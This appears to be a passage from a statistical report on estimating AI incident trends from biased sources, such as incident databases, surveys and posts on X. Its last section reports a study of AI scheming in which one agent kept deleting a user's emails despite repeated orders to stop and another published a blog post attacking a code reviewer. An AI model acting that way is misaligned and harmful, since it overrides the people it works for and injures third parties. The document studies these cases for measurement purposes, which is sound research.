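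Companies that run face-swapping and voice-cloning services could provide a better denominator by counting the videos and voices their customers make. For harms as common as nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, Mengesha and colleagues recommend using platform data and surveys of how many people have been affected instead of incident reports.

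## How estimates fare when reports are few or self-selected

Nobody can check the phases assigned to deepfakes, because no official count of deepfakes exists. California has an official count of self-driving car collisions, because companies must report them within ten days. They must also file their yearly mileage, and they face penalties if they don't comply. Abraham and colleagues used the collision reports to test what an analyst would have learned from the 75 self-driving incidents in the AIID, which come mostly from the news.

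### News reports against collision filings

The match was poor. Over the 85 months they compared, the monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the two series move in perfect step. Late press coverage doesn't explain this. When Abraham and colleagues shifted the AIID series by up to six months in either direction, the correlation rose to at most 0.199, and no shift gave a statistically significant result. (The dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74 months, so the exact window is unclear.)

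The correlation of 0.123 is poor, but a correlation of 1 was not achievable, partly because the monthly counts were small. The AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while companies filed as many as 22 collision reports. If the AIID had picked up 7% of collisions at random, and collisions averaged ten a month with a standard deviation of five, the correlation would be only about 0.4, because most of the variation in such small counts is chance. The AIID also covers some different incidents, including some outside California and some involving Teslas, whose drivers are supposed to supervise the car.

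Abraham and colleagues then sorted the months of each series into their six phases. The two series agreed in 13 of 85 months, or 15.3%. Given how often each phase occurred, two unrelated series would have agreed 9.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. This test was harsher than it needed to be, because the AIID had no incidents in 46 of the months. The rules put those months in the phase "No Evidenced Occurrence", which the official series never entered, so they could not match. In the remaining 39 months the two series agreed a third of the time. If the official phases were as common in those months as in the rest, chance agreement would be about 21% and kappa would be about 0.15, which is still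 poor.

The algorithm for finding breaks did little better. It found five breaks in the official series, in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. In the AIID series it found only two of these, in February 2021 and November 2024, and one in October 2022 that it did not find in the official series.

The Cruise case shows how news reports can suggest the wrong trend. The company suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, after one of them struck and dragged a pedestrian, and its collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, however, the average number of incidents was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in media coverage. The increase was not statistically significant, but an analyst using only the AIID would have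 missed the sharpest fall in the official record.

### Readers who had seen the answer

Abraham and colleagues conclude that people who know the industry can find signals in the AIID that the algorithm could not. They excluded Tesla and incidents outside California, then read the remaining reports for signs that companies had started or stopped driving in new places. They picked out Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022 and the Cruise accident of October 2023. They believe they identified two of the most policy-relevant breaks in the official series this way, apparently those of December 2021 and August 2023.

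The exercise can't support that conclusion, because the authors made the judgement themselves after seeing the official record, with no outside panel and no rule set beforehand for how close a date had to be. June 2022 is six months after the nearest official break. With five breaks in the series, about three-quarters of the months from January 2019 to February 2025 lie within six months of one, so a date picked at random would usually be at least that close. October 2023 is only two months from a break, but a random date would be that close about a third of the time. The reading also missed the other three official breaks, including both that the algorithm had found.

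Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reading identifies when companies changed how much they drove, not when the cars became more or less dangerous. It is plausible that experts add something, since the algorithm had no information about Cruise. To test this, researchers would have to give the reports to specialists who had not seen the official figures and score the dates they wrote down. Self-driving cars are no longer suitable for such a test, because any specialist remembers the suspension.

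A small record is of limited use even if it is unbiased. Suppose a database has 20 incidents one year and 10 the next. If incidents occur independently, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two underlying rates runs from 0.23 to 1.07, so even an apparent halving is compatible with no change. The AIID has 39 self-driving incidents for the four years with mileage data. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents per mile declined over that period, but with a p-value of 0.274, the decline could easily be due to chance. More reports would reduce this random error, but not the bias that arises when the people or events that get reported differ from the rest.

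### A correlation of 0.05 and an error of 25 points

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula for that second kind of error in 2018. Let Y be the quantity of interest, such as whether AI has made a developer faster. Let R be 1 for each person who reports and 0 for everyone else, and let f be the share who report. The average among those who report is the mean of R·Y across the whole population, divided by f. Subtracting the population's true average leaves:

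error = covariance of R and Y / f

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f·(1 − f)). Therefore:

error = ρ × √( (1 − f) / f ) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between reporting and the quantity, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population. Meng's *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) describes ρ as a measure of data quality. In a truly random sample, ρ is zero on average because whether a person is included does not depend on that person's answer.

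Suppose 1% of developers answer a survey, AI has made exactly half of all developers faster, and ρ is 0.05. For an even split σ is 0.5, so the error is:

0.05 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 ≈ 0.05 × 9.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.25

The survey would find that AI had made about 75% of developers faster, when the true figure is 50%. At such a low response rate, even a correlation of 0.05 represents a large difference in who replies. Among 100,000 developers, about 750 of the 50,000 whom AI had helped would answer, compared with about 250 of the other 50,000. The first group would be three times as likely to reply, which is plausible for a questionnaire about AI.

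The formula also shows how little such a survey is worth. A random sample of n people typically misses by σ/√n, so the size of random sample with the same typical error is:

effective sample size ≈ f / ( (1 − f) · ρ² ) = 0.0101/0.0025 ≈ 4

The thousand answers are about as informative as those of four developers chosen at random, but the usual margin of error for a thousand answers is only three percentage points. If ten times as many developers answered from a population ten times as large, the margin would shrink to one point but the error would stay at 25 points. Meng calls this the "Big Data Paradox" and summarizes it as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves", a line repeated in the review *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026).

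Real correlations can be much smaller. For polls of the 2016 American presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for voting for Donald Trump. With that ρ, a poll answered by 1% of voters would underestimate his share by about 2.5 percentage points, enough to get a close election wrong. Nobody has estimated ρ for surveys about AI. About 2% of the people METR emailed answered its survey of technical workers, so the square root is about 7. If the true gains in the value of people's work had a standard deviation of 1x, a ρ of 0.05 would raise the survey's average by about 0.35x, for example from 1.65x to 2x.

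### Large surveys with a known answer

Early in 2021, several large surveys asked Americans whether they had received a Covid-19 vaccine. The CDC was also counting vaccinations, so this is a rare chance to compare a self-selected estimate with an official figure. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) makes the comparison using Meng's formula.

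Delphi, a research group, got about 250,000 responses a week to the survey it ran through Facebook, while the Axios-Ipsos poll got about 1,000 but was much more accurate. The table gives the overestimates up to May 2021, as relayed in *Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding*. The last column, (0.5/error)², is the size of a random sample that would typically have an error that large.

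| Survey | Overestimate (percentage points) | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 17 | 9 people |
| Census Household Pulse | 14 | 13 people |
| Axios-Ipsos | 5 | 100 people |

In the formula, ρ combines error from every source, including people who never saw the survey, people who ignored it and people who answered wrongly. The formula also shows why a quarter of a million answers helped so little. They came from only about one adult in a thousand, so the square root was about 32, and a ρ of roughly 0.01 was enough to produce a 17-point error.

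Bradley and colleagues could calculate ρ only because the CDC had published the true average. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a contribution to the debate that followed, explains that once this average is known, ρ is the only unknown left in the formula. The survey alone can't be used to estimate ρ, because it contains no data on people who didn't respond. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes this point about a worldwide version of the Facebook survey. Surveys about AI have the same problem, since no agency publishes the true number of developers whom AI has made faster.

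### When reweighting works

Pollsters usually correct for self-selection by reweighting. If young people are half the population but 80% of the respondents, the pollster counts each young person's answer less and each older person's more. This removes the bias if, within each group, the people who answer are like the people who don't. Statisticians call that condition "missing at random".

Suppose AI has helped 60% of junior developers and 40% of senior ones, and there are equally many of each, so the true overall figure is 50%. Juniors give 80% of the survey answers. If seniority is the only thing that affects who answers, the raw result is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%, and weighting the two groups equally corrects it to 50%.

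Now suppose that in both groups, developers whom AI has helped are three times as likely to answer. The share of juniors reporting a benefit becomes 1.8/(1.8 + 0.4) ≈ 82%, and the share of seniors 1.2/(1.2 + 0.6) ≈ 67%. Reweighting corrects the imbalance in seniority but lowers the estimate only from about 79% to 74%, which leaves most of the error in place. The usual calculation of effective sample size would not reveal this error, because it accounts for unequal weights but not for bias that remains after weighting.

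Similarly, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that the worldwide survey on Facebook overestimated the share of adults in India with a first vaccine dose by 37 points on average from May to September 2021, even though it had a median of 25,000 respondents there and its answers were weighted. A designed survey of about 2,700 people was off by 14 points. Choosing respondents to match the population has the same weakness as weighting. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found non-response bias in a matched poll for the 2024 American election.

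In studies of AI, the hidden cause of non-response is often the thing the researcher wants to measure. Developers withheld tasks from METR's second trial because they expected AI to help a lot with them. Weighting the data by age, seniority or programming language could not make up for those missing tasks.

### Lower bounds, and lists that share their sources

An analyst who can't correct a count can still treat it as a minimum. Mengesha and colleagues do this in their simulation by excluding any value of harm below the number already recorded. A minimum is most useful when people doubt that something ever happens, because one well-documented case is enough to show that it does.

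However, the AIID accepts alleged harms, so its count is a strict minimum only if the allegations are true. Minimums for two years also don't establish a trend, because a database could have 10 cases for one year and 50 for the next when the true numbers were 5,000 and 1,000.

One can calculate the lowest and highest possible values for a share estimated from a survey without assuming anything about the people who didn't answer. If 1% of developers reply and 75% of them say AI has made them faster, the true share among all developers is between 0.75%, if AI made none of the others faster, and 99.75%, if it made all of them faster. Any narrower range depends on an assumption about the developers who didn't reply.

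Ecologists face a related problem when they count animals they can't all catch. They mark the animals from a first catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The same method, known as capture-recapture, can be applied to two incident databases. If database A has a incidents, database B has b, and m incidents are in both, then:

estimated total = a × b / m

Suppose list A has 100 incidents, list B has 80, and 40 are in both. B contains 40% of A's incidents. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 80/0.4 = 200, which is the same as 100 × 80/40.

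The calculation assumes that being in A makes an incident no more likely to be in B. That assumption fails when both databases draw on the same news. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, 200 reach the press, and each database independently picks up half of those. A and B then have 100 incidents each, with about 50 in common, and the formula gives 100 × 100/50 = 200, which is the number of incidents in the news and leaves out the other 800. In general, if the overlap is k times as large as it would be if the databases were independent, the formula gives the true total divided by k. Here the overlap expected by chance is ten, so k is 5.

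The AIID and the OECD's AIM both collect news reports, so k is probably well above 1 for them. Databases that use different sources may cause the opposite error. If A takes technical failures from social media and B takes deaths and scandals from newspapers, they will rarely overlap, and the estimated total will be far too high. The estimate also rises if an analyst fails to recognise the same event in both lists. In the example with 40 shared incidents, an analyst who matched only 20 of them would get 400 instead of 200.

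Matching is especially difficult with AIM because one entry can cover hundreds of events. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single AIM entry about a study of nearly 700 cases. Those cases came from social media and entered AIM through news coverage of the study, so an apparent second source may only be repeating the first.

### Comparing periods when the bias may change

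A biased count can still show growth correctly if the bias stays the same. If a database records 5% of incidents in both years, the 5% cancels out when the analyst divides one year's count by the other's. This is why Mengesha and colleagues compare periods and describe trends as "more robust to stable biases" than absolute values. But if the share recorded rises from 5% to 10%, the measured growth factor is double the true one.

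Assuming a stable bias is a weaker assumption than assuming a complete count, and it may be reasonable over a short period with unchanged methods. But the bias can change even when the question and the population stay the same. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys of Covid-19 vaccination among people aged 18 to 59 with official figures. Seven of the eight surveys that began between February and June 2021 underestimated vaccination, typically by a small margin. Later surveys were less accurate. Of all 34 surveys, 29 had a statistically significant error, and 24 of those overestimated vaccination, by up to 17.8 points.

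If an analyst had compared an early survey that was three points too low with a later one that was ten points too high, the apparent rise in vaccination would have been 13 points too large, a bigger error than in either survey alone.

Google Flu Trends failed for a similar reason, when changes to the search engine altered the number of searches per case of flu. In the self-driving record, the share of incidents that reached the AIID evidently rose after Cruise's suspension, as collisions fell. Media attention often follows a change in harm, so the reporting bias may shift most in the months when a nowcaster most needs it to hold steady.

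### Giving no number

The last option is to decline to estimate, as Mengesha and colleagues did for AI-assisted attacks and scams. They regard this as a finding in itself. Declining prevents false precision and shows governments and companies which data are missing.

Declining to give an estimate also has a drawback, because the public and the press will look for one elsewhere. Early in 2026, a post on the AIID's blog described deepfake-enabled fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, a headline in *The Guardian* cited the blog post as a "study" that had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale.

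An analyst who cannot give an estimate can still state what would have to be true for each conclusion to hold. For example, the analyst might not know whether AI agents have become more dangerous per use, but might be able to say that they have unless use has tripled. Readers with better information on use can then work out which conclusion holds.

### Counting misbehaviour from posts on X

In 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for signs of AI scheming in users' posts instead of newspaper reports. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of an AI system's users or developers. The count also included behaviour that was only covert or only against the user's wishes. The UK AI Security Institute funded the work. Simon Mylius also co-wrote both papers on incident monitoring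 by Abraham, Mengesha and their colleagues.

They searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and narrowed them down in four steps:

1. They collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read the text and screenshots of the rest and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts at least 5, the score for clear evidence that a mundane explanation fits less well.
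4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, mostly with software, which left 698 incidents.

In one incident, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages despite repeated orders to stop. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that had submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. No incident scored 9, and most of the harm was small or easy to reverse.

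The total depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. A minimum score of 6 would have left 182, and a minimum of 7 would have left 30. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, lists 44. The two collections have different sources and criteria, so neither total measures how common such behaviour is.

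Two experts rated 52 posts to check the scoring. Their scores agreed well with each other (weighted kappa 0.70), and Opus 4.6's agreed well with their consensus (0.77). But the researchers had chosen the 52 posts to include every type of behaviour they had identified, while in the full set only about one post in 200 scored 5 or more. If Opus wrongly passed just 0.25% of the 183,420 posts, it would add about 460 false cases, roughly half of the 895. A test on 52 posts could not detect an error rate that low. Fake screenshots could also add false cases, though the researchers instructed the model to be conservative and to mark down jokes and promotions.

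The growth is harder to dismiss than the total:

| Measure | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents scoring at least 5 | 65 | 319 | 4.9x |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7x |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3x |

A constant false-positive rate can't explain this, since false positives would have grown only as fast as the screened posts, by 1.7x. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use the last two rows as baselines for attention. Incidents nearly tripled relative to the screened posts and more than tripled relative to negative posts. Their statistical tests rule out chance as an explanation, but not a change in what people choose to post.

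The baselines are a sensible check on general interest in AI misbehaviour, but they don't capture changes in the kind of post people write. If programmers became more likely to attach a screenshot of the whole exchange, more posts would score 5 even if the number of complaints and the agents' behaviour stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge this. The baselines could also remove too much, because some of the extra discussion was presumably a reaction to real incidents.

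The study has no corresponding adjustment for use. Suppose that the growth in screened posts measures the growth in reporting perfectly. Then:

4.9 = 1.7 (reporting) × 2.9 (use × incidents per use)

If people used agents 1.5 times as much in the last month as in the first, incidents per use rose about 1.9-fold. If use grew 2.9-fold, incidents per use did not change, and if use quadrupled, they fell by more than a quarter. Growth of that size is plausible, since Anthropic's annualised revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Revenue is only a rough proxy for use, but the rise in incidents doesn't show that AI systems became more inclined to scheme.

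People can also change what they use agents for. An expert quoted by Common Dreams expected marketing to lead more people to deploy AI for riskier purposes. An agent with permission to delete files has more opportunity to do damage than a chatbot that only answers questions, so the right measure of exposure would be hours of work with such permissions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that they lack a denominator and that the rise could come from more capable models, wider use, different reporting habits or a greater tendency to misbehave.

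Shaffer Shane and colleagues' sample is self-selected in several ways. Users of X are disproportionately technology professionals, and many developers can't share transcripts because their work is confidential. People also have to notice the behaviour before they can post about it, so the most successful deception would be missing. But the researchers found many incidents that journalists had ignored, and they report that the AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of them. Posts can also be collected within minutes, whereas database entries can take months.

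The think tank now applies the method continuously through its Loss of Control Observatory. The observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The OECD's monitor again logged the news as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

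The near-doubling looks less striking when compared with the original study, which found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. If the observatory still counts in the same way, the July figure was about the same as in late winter. Anthropic's annualised revenue had meanwhile more than doubled. Incidents per use may therefore have fallen since March, or people may have stopped posting about failures that no longer surprised them. It isn't possible to tell which from posts on X alone. AI companies could tell, because their internal monitoring data also cover the interactions in which nothing went wrong.
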